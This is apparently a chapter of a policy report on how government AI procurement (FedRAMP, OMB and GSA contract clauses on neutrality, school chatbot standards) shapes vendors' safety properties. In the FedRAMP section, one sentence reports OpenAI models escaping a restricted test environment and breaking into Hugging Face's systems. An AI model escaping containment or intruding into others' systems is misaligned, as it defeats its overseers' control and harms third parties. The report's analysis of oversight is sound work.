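Researchers could start to separate these cases by comparing successive versions of the same FactSheet with independent tests of the product at each date. The necessary records may exist, because vendors pledged to complete and maintain their FactSheets on an earlier registration form, the GovAI Coalition's *General Vendor Information*. Comparing these products with similar ones whose makers never filled in the form would help rule out improvements that would have happened anyway.

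### An incomplete answer can start a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that governments should keep using the FactSheet, and that its most realistic use is to begin a relationship in which the vendor reveals more over time. A privacy specialist described a vendor that "felt safe in the relationship" because it knew the form was not a trap. The vendor's answers were imperfect, but it and the agency went on to improve the system together. This is one interviewee's account, but it is the closest the study comes to evidence that a product changed.

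Vague answers can be useful because they show a buyer what to ask next. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". If the chatbot vendor gave the same answer about self-harm, the school could ask who reviews the conversations, how soon, and what they changed after the last review, all of which a vendor with a real process could answer in a few minutes.

Johnson and colleagues describe a vendor of autonomous drones that told a city where its technology was inaccurate. The city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of those places, so the vendor's candour probably reduced a risk even though the product stayed the same. A buyer can act on a known weakness by restricting how staff use a product, which is often quicker than waiting for the vendor to fix it.

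In *New research*, a post for techbetter, Dotan, who co-wrote the study, advises agencies to judge a FactSheet by whether it is informative enough to start a conversation. But conversations take time and expertise, which small cities lack, and a friendly relationship may make an official slower to reject a vendor. The researchers worked closely with the coalition and interviewed its more active members, who may find such relationships easier to build than most buyers would. They recommend combining the FactSheet with independent audits, trials and the buyer's own tests, and they want governments to tell each other how products performed. Under the coalition's original plan for the registry, agencies would report which vendors' AI they had used.

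A school must treat bidders equally, so it could not hold a long private exchange with one vendor during a tender. It could have that conversation before the tender opens, then ask every bidder the questions that proved useful. It could also ask each finalist to run its chatbot on the same unseen conversations, so that the school would have results to compare and would not have to trust anyone's description.

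## Which safety properties has US government cloud purchasing produced?

The US government set up FedRAMP in 2011 to help federal agencies judge cloud vendors' answers. Federal policy directs agencies to use only cloud services that have passed FedRAMP, so vendors need to pass it to sell those services to a very large customer. OpenAI and Google have both taken chatbots through it.

### How a service gets through

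The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, runs the programme. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) sets out the traditional process, which starts by assigning the service an impact level. A service is "low" if a leak, corrupted data or an outage would do limited harm, "moderate" if the harm would be serious, and "high" if it could be severe or catastrophic, as with many police and health systems. In April 2023 about three quarters of the authorisations in use were moderate.

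The impact level determines the baseline, a fixed list of security controls based on NIST's catalogue. The process then has five steps:

1. The vendor writes a security plan that explains how the service meets each control.
2. The vendor hires an outside assessor, which tests the controls and reports any weaknesses.
3. The vendor draws up a schedule for fixing those weaknesses.
4. A federal agency that wants the product, known as the sponsor, reviews the documents and authorises its own use of the service.
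5. FedRAMP's staff review the documents too, then list the service as authorised in a public marketplace.

Other agencies can reuse the documents, although each still has to authorise its own use. After that comes continuous monitoring, in which the vendor reports security incidents and the assessor returns periodically to test the controls again. (Vendors could once go through a board of three departments' technology chiefs instead of finding a sponsor.)

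The vendor pays the assessor, a conflict of interest that researchers have studied in experiments on auditors. The sponsor also wants to use the service. FedRAMP's own staff are therefore the only reviewers with no obvious reason to want it to pass.

### Costs and delays

GAO sent questionnaires to 13 vendors, and eight estimated what authorisation had cost them. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million, partly because the vendors counted different things. One vendor's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business reported $3 million for its assessor, labour, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. FSCAC, the programme's advisory committee, asked in a draft memo why authorisation took 18 months. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that vendors who were halfway through the board's process when it closed faced "indefinite uncertainty" and continuing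 monitoring costs.

Much of this expense doesn't depend on how much the vendor sells. Suppose authorisation costs $3 million and a vendor keeps 30% of its federal sales as profit (an invented margin). A vendor with $100 million a year in federal sales recovers the cost in about five weeks, but one with $1 million a year needs ten years. The small vendor will probably stay out of the market, however secure its product is.

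The vendors' answers also contain some of the better evidence that FedRAMP changes products and doesn't only require vendors to describe them. Vendors told GAO that they had to update their infrastructure to meet federal requirements, and three of them, including two small businesses, counted this work in their estimates.

### 20x and its Key Security Indicators

In March 2025 GSA announced a replacement called FedRAMP 20x. FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) argued that most of the assessment of a simple modern cloud service could be automated and continuous if vendors no longer had to describe every control in prose.

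FedRAMP 20x replaces the baseline with Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a secure service does. The consultancy Elevate Consult counts 46 in ten families. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) calls for passwordless logins where feasible, or else strong passwords plus a second check that resists phishing. Another calls for the vendor to lock administrators' accounts when it sees suspicious activity.

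A preview version of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* required vendors to write a goal with clear pass and fail criteria for each indicator, identify what they would check, and describe the automated check and how often it would run. Under the old process, a vendor might write a paragraph saying that all its administrators used secure logins, and the assessor might inspect a sample of accounts. Under FedRAMP 20x, a program can check every account every night, so the vendor can learn of a badly protected account the next morning instead of at the assessor's next visit.

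FedRAMP tested the idea on volunteers. In the first phase, 26 vendors tried to automate checks for all the indicators, and each had an assessor examine its approach, according to a FedRAMP blog post (2025). By September 2025, 12 of the 26 had low-level authorisations. In the second phase, which ended in March 2026, eight of 14 submissions received moderate authorisations. FedRAMP called both groups "initial" and expected to authorise more, so these are not final pass rates. The first phase was open to anyone, but the second required vendors to submit proposals to enter, so the phases aren't comparable either.

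The programme left the pilot stage in June 2026 with a single set of rules. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 3 August 2026 | Applications open for Class A, a new entry-level certificate |
| 31 August 2026 | Applications open for Class B (formerly low) and Class C (formerly moderate) |
| 1 January 2027 | The new rules become mandatory for everyone, including services authorised the old way |
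| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new applications under the old process, known as Rev5 |

Existing Rev5 authorisations should end by the close of 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026). FedRAMP now calls an authorisation a "certification". Vendors that apply under 20x don't need a sponsor, which removes one obstacle for small companies.

### The fast track for chatbots

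On 12 August 2025, a council of federal technology chiefs asked FedRAMP to prioritize AI services, according to GSA. Six days later, FedRAMP (2025) published criteria for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely, and a service had to meet all of them.

| Criterion | Group of safety properties |
|---|---|
| Single sign-on | Account and data security |
| Automated provisioning, which opens and closes accounts as staff join and leave | Account and data security |
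| Role-based access, which limits what each kind of user can do | Account and data security |
| Real-time analytics | Mainly an administrative feature, though it may reveal misuse of accounts |
| Separation of customer data, so that nothing a model learns from it leaves without permission | Account and data security |
| Ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months | Account and data security, with some organisational processes |
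| Demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council | None |
| Availability through GSA's main purchasing schedule | None |

None of these criteria concerns what the AI says. A chatbot could qualify even if it invented legal advice, flattered its users and gave in to the simplest jailbreak. The ten families of Key Security Indicators cover areas such as staff training, backups and suppliers, but none covers a model's answers either.

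This is partly because Congress set up FedRAMP to assess the security of cloud services, while agencies can put terms about a model's behaviour in their contracts. But security and behaviour can be hard to separate. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). Faster repairs would help protect a cloud service from somebody else's misbehaving model, but they would not change how that model behaves.

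### Which features came first?

Three AI services had qualified for the fast track by December 2025. ChatGPT was first, followed by Perplexity, an AI search service, and apparently Gemini for Government. The evidence for Gemini is that FedRAMP itself is listed as its assessor, an arrangement FedRAMP (2025) announced for fast-tracked services.

| Service | First 20x authorisation | Government edition | Did the required features exist before the criteria? |
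|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 9 January 2026 | Separate workspace, extra access restrictions, fewer functions | Almost certainly |
| Gemini for Government | 21 January 2026 | AI package for agencies, built on Google's existing cloud | Probably |
| Perplexity Enterprise | 1 February 2026 | Recognises most federal networks and gives their users stronger security | Unclear |

FedRAMP published the criteria on 18 August 2025 and added ChatGPT to the list of qualifying services on 2 September, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026). The list described ChatGPT as having "all required enterprise features". OpenAI is unlikely to have built single sign-on, automated provisioning, role-based access and analytics in 15 days, and corporate customers want all four anyway. The fast track selected products that already had these features, and FedRAMP may even have written its criteria with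 existing products in mind.

FedRAMP is probably why OpenAI built a separate edition for government. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that software connecting to this edition must use a designated government address, which a corporate customer would have no use for, and that OpenAI runs the edition with extra access restrictions. An agency can't convert its existing workspace, although OpenAI can move its users and their conversations to a new one. Some of the privacy terms, including the promise not to train models on customers' data, are the same as in the commercial product, so they can't be attributed to government purchasing.

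The process also led to some loss of function. The government edition lacks some commercial features and searches a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. This might reduce exposure to malicious pages, but answers can be out of date. FedRAMP's rules don't seem to require the stored copy, since Perplexity offers live search inside its own certified service.

OpenAI's security and engineering teams also collected evidence for the indicators and went through rounds of review before the company announced a moderate authorisation in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) did not identify any protection added to pass, so outsiders can't tell how much of this work changed the product and how much documented it.

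Gemini is the clearest case of a certificate that required little new engineering. Google's assistant already had the older high-level authorisation, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Google's Gemini GenAI Tools Gain FedRAMP High Certification*, before FedRAMP wrote the AI criteria. The later 20x certificate is at the low level, and Google Cloud tells agencies that it covers only information they could release to the public. For anything more sensitive, agencies have to rely on the older authorisation.

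Perplexity is harder to judge because its government edition came out in September 2025, just over two months before the company qualified for the fast track, as FedScoop reported. The company may have built the edition in response to the criteria or already had it under way. By November 2026 Perplexity had gone further than the others. It had received the first Class C certificate under the full rules, while ChatGPT still had a pilot certificate (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*).

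Anthropic instead brought Claude to agencies through an environment that the software company Palantir runs for vendors that need accreditation. This let Anthropic rely on security work that Palantir had done. By November 2026, Anthropic had also started the 20x process with a product of its own.

### How Microsoft's GCC High was approved

In a 2026 investigation, ProPublica used internal memos and interviews to reconstruct the approval of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government work. An outside assessor and the Justice Department had examined the product, and the department began using it in 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. Members of the review team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

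Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where encryption began and ended. The reviewers narrowed their request to the email service and provided a template, but never got diagrams they considered adequate. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again.

Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. A new FedRAMP team took up the case in 2024 and managed to examine two of the product's many services. It found problems with how quickly Microsoft fixed flaws, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product anyway on 26 December 2024. The reviewers explained in their summary that a refusal would affect the agencies already using it. FedRAMP attached conditions and warned agencies about unknown risks in an accompanying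 report.

Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says it supplied comprehensive documentation, and its negotiator complained that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. That complaint has some merit, because a vendor can't reliably meet an undefined requirement. But two different teams, using different kinds of evidence, ended their reviews with the same doubts.

The outside assessors did not settle those doubts. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms hired by Microsoft had privately admitted they couldn't get the information for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings, knowing that firms might not criticise a client openly. Kratos, one of the two firms, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine.

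FedRAMP's review failed to keep GCC High out mainly because agencies could use the product during the review. After nearly five years, too many depended on it for FedRAMP to reject it. Something similar could happen with AI. FedRAMP says agencies already widely use products with pilot certificates, whose makers have not yet shown that they meet the full rules.

### A security floor or a reward for documents?

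The reviewers complained that they could not tell whether GCC High was secure, and none of this proves that it was insecure. The evidence about GCC, Microsoft's cheaper government service, is more direct. FedRAMP had fully authorised GCC before Chinese state hackers broke into it in 2023 and stole senior officials' emails. An authorised service can therefore fail badly, but one break-in is weak evidence about the hundreds of other services on the list.

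In its audit, GAO examined how agencies used FedRAMP, what it cost and what participants found difficult, but did not measure whether authorised services suffered fewer breaches. A researcher could compare them with similar unauthorised services. Some federal data might exist for this, since nine agencies told the White House budget office that they were using unauthorised cloud services in early fiscal year 2023.

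There is still a reasonable case that FedRAMP raised baseline security. Vendors changed their infrastructure to pass, and OpenAI runs a more restricted service for agencies than for companies. The reviews also seem to have found real faults. One reviewer told the Justice Department that the team had found a problem in every part of Microsoft's system it had managed to see inside.

The argument that FedRAMP rewards documents draws on the same events. The Justice Department learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft was using engineers in China to maintain its cloud systems. The security plan Microsoft had given the department did not mention foreign engineers, though Microsoft says it told officials in other ways. The reporting led Microsoft to end the practice in government systems, which the review had not done. In a separate case, prosecutors have charged a former Accenture employee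 with hiding a cloud platform's defects from assessors and telling colleagues to conceal them during demonstrations. The employee has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which is not accused of wrongdoing, says it reported the matter itself.

FedRAMP's official purpose has also shifted towards providing documentation. The 2024 White House reform called for an expert programme that could test vendors' security claims. GSA now says FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", only to give agencies the information to decide for themselves, which many lack the staff to do. FedRAMP has roughly two dozen employees and its smallest budget in a decade, and it has been authorising services in record numbers.

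Each reading seems right for a different kind of vendor. FedRAMP could make a small company rebuild its infrastructure because rejecting the company would have inconvenienced almost nobody. It had much less power over a supplier that the Justice Department already depended on.

### Does automated evidence fix this?

An automated check is harder to pass with good writing. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells tools for automating such checks, considers limits on network traffic a strong candidate for automation. This seems right, because a program can test whether a server accepts connections from the open internet.

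A program checks only what somebody has told it to check, though. Suppose a vendor's program finds that all 200 administrator accounts in the main directory have secure logins, and reports 100%. If another 15 administrator accounts without secure logins are on an old system that the program never queries, the true figure is 93%. Under the preview rules, the vendor wrote the pass criteria and listed what it would check, so an assessor still has to ask what the program leaves out.

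More than half of the 46 indicators also require vendors to review something "persistently", which a vendor can do without improving security. In the first pilot, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* asked vendors to ensure that all employees received security training. The 2026 text asks them to keep reviewing whether relevant training is effective. This is a better requirement, but software can check whether a review took place much more easily than whether staff would recognise a fraudulent email. Another indicator asks vendors to review and demonstrate executives' support for security goals, and a calendar entry for a quarterly meeting might count as automated evidence of that support.

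Automated checks improve security more when the same system also fixes the problems it finds. According to FedRAMP, Meridian, a training software company in the pilot, automatically enforced secure values for some of its settings as well as checking them. The 2026 indicators include automatic enforcement, but it is optional in some cases.

Some of the new requirements call for action that FedRAMP can observe. Every quarter, it emails the security contact for each certified service to check that they reply. In July 2026, 652 services responded and ten did not, even after several more messages. FedRAMP began revoking those ten certificates. The test is crude, but the buyer learns whether anyone at the service is paying attention. Another new rule cuts the deadline for reporting some security incidents to as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated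 Rules for 2026* (2026).

It is unclear whether the rules on fixing flaws will make software safer. Waterman wants vendors to fix exploitable flaws within days, and some reply that they lack the resources. Federal News Network's commentary *What software vendors need to know about the new FedRAMP rules* (2026) predicts that the providers with the best evidence will do better than those with the fewest findings. "Evidence buys time," it advises. Allowing more time on this basis could be sensible, because a vendor that can show a flaw is out of attackers' reach should fix a more dangerous one first, but it could also reward the vendor that is best at explaining delays.

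Changing the assessor may matter as much as automating the evidence. FedRAMP assessed the first AI services itself, so no vendor paid its assessor. But FedRAMP had its own reason to want the services to pass. It had promised to help the vendors encourage agencies to adopt their products, and its director's letter to the programme's board described rapid adoption across government as the expected result.

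Automation also works best on services that were already fairly easy to assess. FedRAMP designed 20x around simple services built for the cloud, whereas GCC High rests on decades of older code that even Microsoft's engineers struggled to map, according to people who worked on it. Microsoft and every other holder of a Rev5 authorisation must adopt the new rules from January 2027. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* warns that vendors that don't adjust will lose their certification. The ten services whose vendors ignored their email were probably easy to threaten. The rules will face a stronger test if the vendor of a product that several departments use every day can't produce the evidence. FedRAMP would then have to choose again between enforcing the rule and letting the agencies that depend on the product keep using it.

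## What happens when a contract specifies how a model must behave?

FedRAMP assesses a chatbot's security, while any requirements for its answers are set in the contracts that agencies sign with vendors. Since December 2025, US agencies that buy a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) have had to include contract terms on two behavioural properties, truthfulness and political neutrality.

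### The order on "woke AI"

The policy began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under the order, agencies may buy only LLMs whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
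- Ideological neutrality: the model does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments, unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

The order describes three failures. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as Vikings and the Pope, when users asked for images of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third advised against misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). All three examples involve the same political leaning, but the second principle covers partisan judgments of any kind.

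The order presents these requirements as conditions of purchase. It says the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work but is obliged not to buy slanted ones. A purchase condition may have much the same practical effect as regulation on a developer that sells the same model to everyone.

The order lets vendors meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing ideological judgments. They can do this by revealing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), their specifications or their test results. A model with a slant could therefore arguably comply, but only if the vendor disclosed the slant.

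### What vendors must hand over

The White House budget office, OMB, issued instructions to agencies in December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request at least four things from anyone selling an LLM:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
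- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

An agency can request an enhanced level if it thinks the planned use calls for it, for instance because the public will talk to the chatbot. This level covers four subjects.

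| Subject | Examples of what an agency might request |
|---|---|
| Training and instructions | Steps that affect factual accuracy; the system prompt; what the safety filters block; changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of bias tests; benchmark scores for honesty, helpfulness or accuracy |
| Controls for the agency | Ways to add instructions, compare models or make the model cite its sources |
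| Changes by intermediaries | Filters, prompts or extra training added by a vendor that did not develop the model |

A vendor can often meet the minimum level with documents the developer has already written. Neither level sets a score that a model has to reach. Under the memo, agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. If they do, the order requires the vendor to pay for decommissioning the system.

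Agencies need to add the terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before extending a contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

### Three versions of one clause

GSA was meanwhile drafting a standard AI clause for its contracts. It circulated a draft in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and published a version in March that drew heavy criticism. It published a revised version in June and issued the final text in late September, which took effect on 19 October. The clause is formally a "deviation" from GSA's existing regulations, a status that let GSA use it before completing full rulemaking.

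| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the model follows both principles | The contractor must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Other companies' models | The contractor answers for every AI provider it uses | Separate terms for four kinds of company | Terms pass down to subcontractors that handle government data |
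| AI inside office software | Covered | Excluded in common commercial products | Covered where the AI is a material feature |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning | No cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The June draft was more lenient toward contractors in most respects but stricter on neutrality. Lawyers at Jenner & Block noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) that a contractor could no longer excuse a biased model by citing its supplier's commercial practices. But GSA now had to give written notice of a violation and time to fix it before making the contractor pay for decommissioning, as Crowell & Moring explains in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

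More than 75 comments arrived over the summer, and many objected that the clause gave companies duties they could not carry out, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform like its own responsible for everything a third party's model does. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to write one for the whole government. Nvidia argued that a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download could not meet the terms, because it may never see government data or know that an agency uses the model, and that contractors would therefore have to avoid its work. Microsoft raised similar concerns about open and third-party models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, said companies in its members' position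 generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality".

All these companies would benefit from lighter terms, but the objection about control is a good one. Like the vendor of a homework chatbot, a company can do little about a model it rents. Civil liberties groups, which had no contracts to protect, attacked the unbiased AI principles themselves.

GSA gave way on much of this. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency had mostly removed the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from the final text, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". The rules on foreign control exempt models whose makers publish everything, including the training data, but not models whose makers publish only the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A GSA spokesperson said the changes would reduce duplicated work, clarify what contractors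 had to do and make the clause more commercially workable.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" and thought it showed how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and contractually. The other reactions in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) were more guarded. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text left less room for "political weaponization", though an official could still try to coerce a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but said parts of the clause could still deter technology companies. Microsoft declined to comment, and Palantir and Nvidia did not respond.

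### What the final text requires

The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) and Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describe the main duties:

- Data use: hosting, support and similar companies may see government data only as far as the contract makes it necessary. At the end of the contract, the contractor must permanently delete the data and anything built from it for the government, including specially trained model weights. The March and June drafts also banned contractors from training models on government data, and Will's account of the final changes does not mention lifting that ban.
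- Disclosure: on request, the contractor must supply documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles. For systems that work through several steps, it must provide a summary of recorded actions and sources. The clause itself warns that this is not a faithful account of the model's reasoning.
- Permitted uses: the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. The June draft limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract, and Will reports no change to this.
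- Neutrality: the contractor must use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.
- Incident reporting: the contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. It has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. The earlier drafts also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents.

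Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version, while the old model is still running. The seven-day deadline is of limited use because it starts when the contractor identifies the change, and by then users may have had the worse model for weeks.

Contractors that rent a model have weaker duties. They must pass on the provider's notice of retirement within five business days and use their best efforts to arrange access to the successor. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its models on 30 November. A contractor that used the model and was already bound by the clause would have had until 7 October to tell its agency. The agency would then have had 54 days to test a replacement, if one was available.

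### Developers' tests of even-handedness

AI companies were working on political bias before the order. In February 2025 OpenAI added guidance on objectivity to its Model Spec, the published rules for its models' behaviour. In April 2025 Meta said that its Llama 4 model declined fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and showed a strong political lean about half as often.

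Two more detailed tests came out after the order but before OMB's memo. OpenAI described the first in *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025). It used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another AI model graded the answers for five kinds of bias, such as giving a personal political opinion or covering only one side. GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias, but this figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

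*Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes the second. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair requesting the same kind of help from opposing political positions. One might request an essay in favour of stricter voter identification laws and the other an essay against them (an invented example). An AI grader judged whether the model had helped both sides equally well.

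| Model | Share of pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The companies have since replaced all of these models. Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it wrote the test and used one of its own models as the main grader, although it released the test for others to run and did not come first. Llama 4's low score and Meta's announcement could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because Meta counted refusals and strong leanings while Anthropic compared the quality of two answers.

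It is hard to attribute these tests to the order. Anthropic says it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, although the timing fits and companies that hoped to sell to the government had an obvious reason to publish. The tests may also have influenced the government's guidance. A month after Anthropic published its method, OMB's memo gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias test that agencies could ask about.

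### Neutrality has no agreed measure

When an agency sends two chatbots the same number of conservative and liberal requests, two reasonable tests of neutrality can rank the chatbots differently.

| | Conservative requests refused | Liberal requests refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20% | 20% | None |
| Chatbot B | 6% | 2% | 4 points |

Chatbot A treats the two sides identically, but B is more useful to both. If the contract measured only the gap between the sides, A would win, and B's vendor could close its gap most easily by refusing liberal requests more often, which would make nobody better off.

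The two principles can also conflict. If a user asks for an essay built on a false claim about vaccines, a truthful model will point out the error. The opposite essay has no matching error, so a test for identical treatment would count the difference as bias. A grader could allow for this, but would first have to decide which political claims are false, and the two sides often disagree about that.

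For now, compliance rests mainly on documents. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for not specifying how much detail a model card needs. OMB's earlier memo on buying AI required independent evaluation, but the newer memo does not mention it. Hickok's organisation had campaigned for independent evaluation, but the omission is clear from the memo itself. The final GSA clause has a similar weakness, because a contractor can show "reasonable efforts" with records of what its engineers tried, regardless of what the model later outputs.

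The clause lets the government run automated assessments of the system its employees actually use, checking for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend the system at any time. That is more power than city officials have when a vendor leaves a box blank, but the clause sets no pass mark and doesn't define ideological content. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried that an official could label any disliked material "ideological" and turn the vendor away.

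GSA's earlier drafts allowed the government to keep its benchmarks secret. The June version made an exception for cases where the government used the results against a contractor. Secrecy helps because a vendor can't train a model to pass questions the vendor has never seen. But it also leaves honest vendors guessing what "neutral" means. Microsoft made a similar complaint about FedRAMP, saying it had no standard for the diagrams it wanted.

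The best-known complaint so far concerns Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation told OMB that Grok had claimed a "white genocide" was taking place in South Africa and had repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. The coalition argued that this violated the order. Hickok reported that, as of March 2026, the administration had taken no action and was still expanding its use of Grok. Yet Grok 4 had scored 96% on Anthropic's test, which compares paired political requests. Such a test would not necessarily catch a model that brings up a conspiracy theory unprompted, so an agency that relied on it alone could miss one of the failures the order was meant to prevent.

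The financial penalty may also be too small to matter. xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency. If an agency placed an order at that price under the new clause and then cancelled it because of bias, the clause's 25% cap would limit what the contractor owed to about ten cents. Losing future government business would threaten vendors much more, but only if they believed that the government would act on a bad result. But pricing is changing. In October 2026 GSA's deal for Anthropic's Claude moved from introductory per-user prices to charges based on use, according to MeriTalk, and larger orders would raise the maximum penalty.

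### Must a model be available for any lawful use?

The March draft contained a much more direct demand about behaviour. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* noted that these terms would override the vendor's terms of service, reversing a decade of GSA efforts to accommodate commercial software terms.

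The Defense Department was already in a dispute with Anthropic over similar wording. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the department gave the company an ultimatum to allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes", and that the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the two sides failed to agree. Anthropic had wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department said it did not plan to do either, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the department could carry out.

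There are serious arguments for and against letting a developer restrict how a government uses its model. Elected governments answer to courts and voters for how they use their tools, while a software company answers mainly to its owners. A military that depends on a model also needs to know that it won't refuse in the middle of an operation, or start refusing after the company revises its policy. The case for restrictions is that the law may not yet cover what a new technology makes possible, and the agency that wants to use the model is often the first to judge what is lawful. A developer may also know that its model is too unreliable for a particular task. In that case the restriction is like a crane's load limit, which applies however good the buyer's intentions are.

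The March draft would have affected some safeguards more than others, because it did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. Suppose an agency's security team asks a chatbot to write a fake scam email for staff training. The vendor would have had to switch off a separate filter that blocked the request because of company policy, but could have kept a refusal that came from the model's training. The agency might not be able to tell whether the filter or the training was responsible. Vendors that wanted to keep a restriction would therefore have had a reason to build it into the model, where it is harder to adjust for one customer with a legitimate need.

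GSA removed both terms in June, after contractors and their lawyers pointed out the conflict with built-in safety policies. The dispute with the Defense Department, which negotiates its own contracts, continued. In June 2026 Nextgov reported that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during the dispute. Anthropic's relations with civilian agencies had improved by the end of October, when GSA expanded its deal for Claude.

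Unlike the March ban on refusals, the final clause requires a contractor that materially weakens its model's guardrails to tell the government within a week and describe any harm it has found. An agency can still press for the removal of a particular restriction in its own negotiations, and the vendor will have to decide whether to agree in order to get the contract.

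## Which safety properties do schools' requirements produce?

US agencies now ask for truthful and even-handed models without setting a score for either quality. England's Department for Education has been more specific about chatbots for pupils, and lists phrases the chatbots should avoid, such as "You can trust me". It published its first guidance in January 2025 as "product safety expectations" and a longer version in January 2026 as "product safety standards".

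### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The 2025 list had seven areas. The 2026 list kept them and added four more, mostly about what a chatbot might do to a child over weeks or months.

| Area | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Vendors could build filters in or put a separate product on top | Filters should be part of the product |
| Monitoring | Alert local supervisors to harmful searches and safeguarding concerns | Also alert a named safeguarding lead, and report how long each pupil uses the product |
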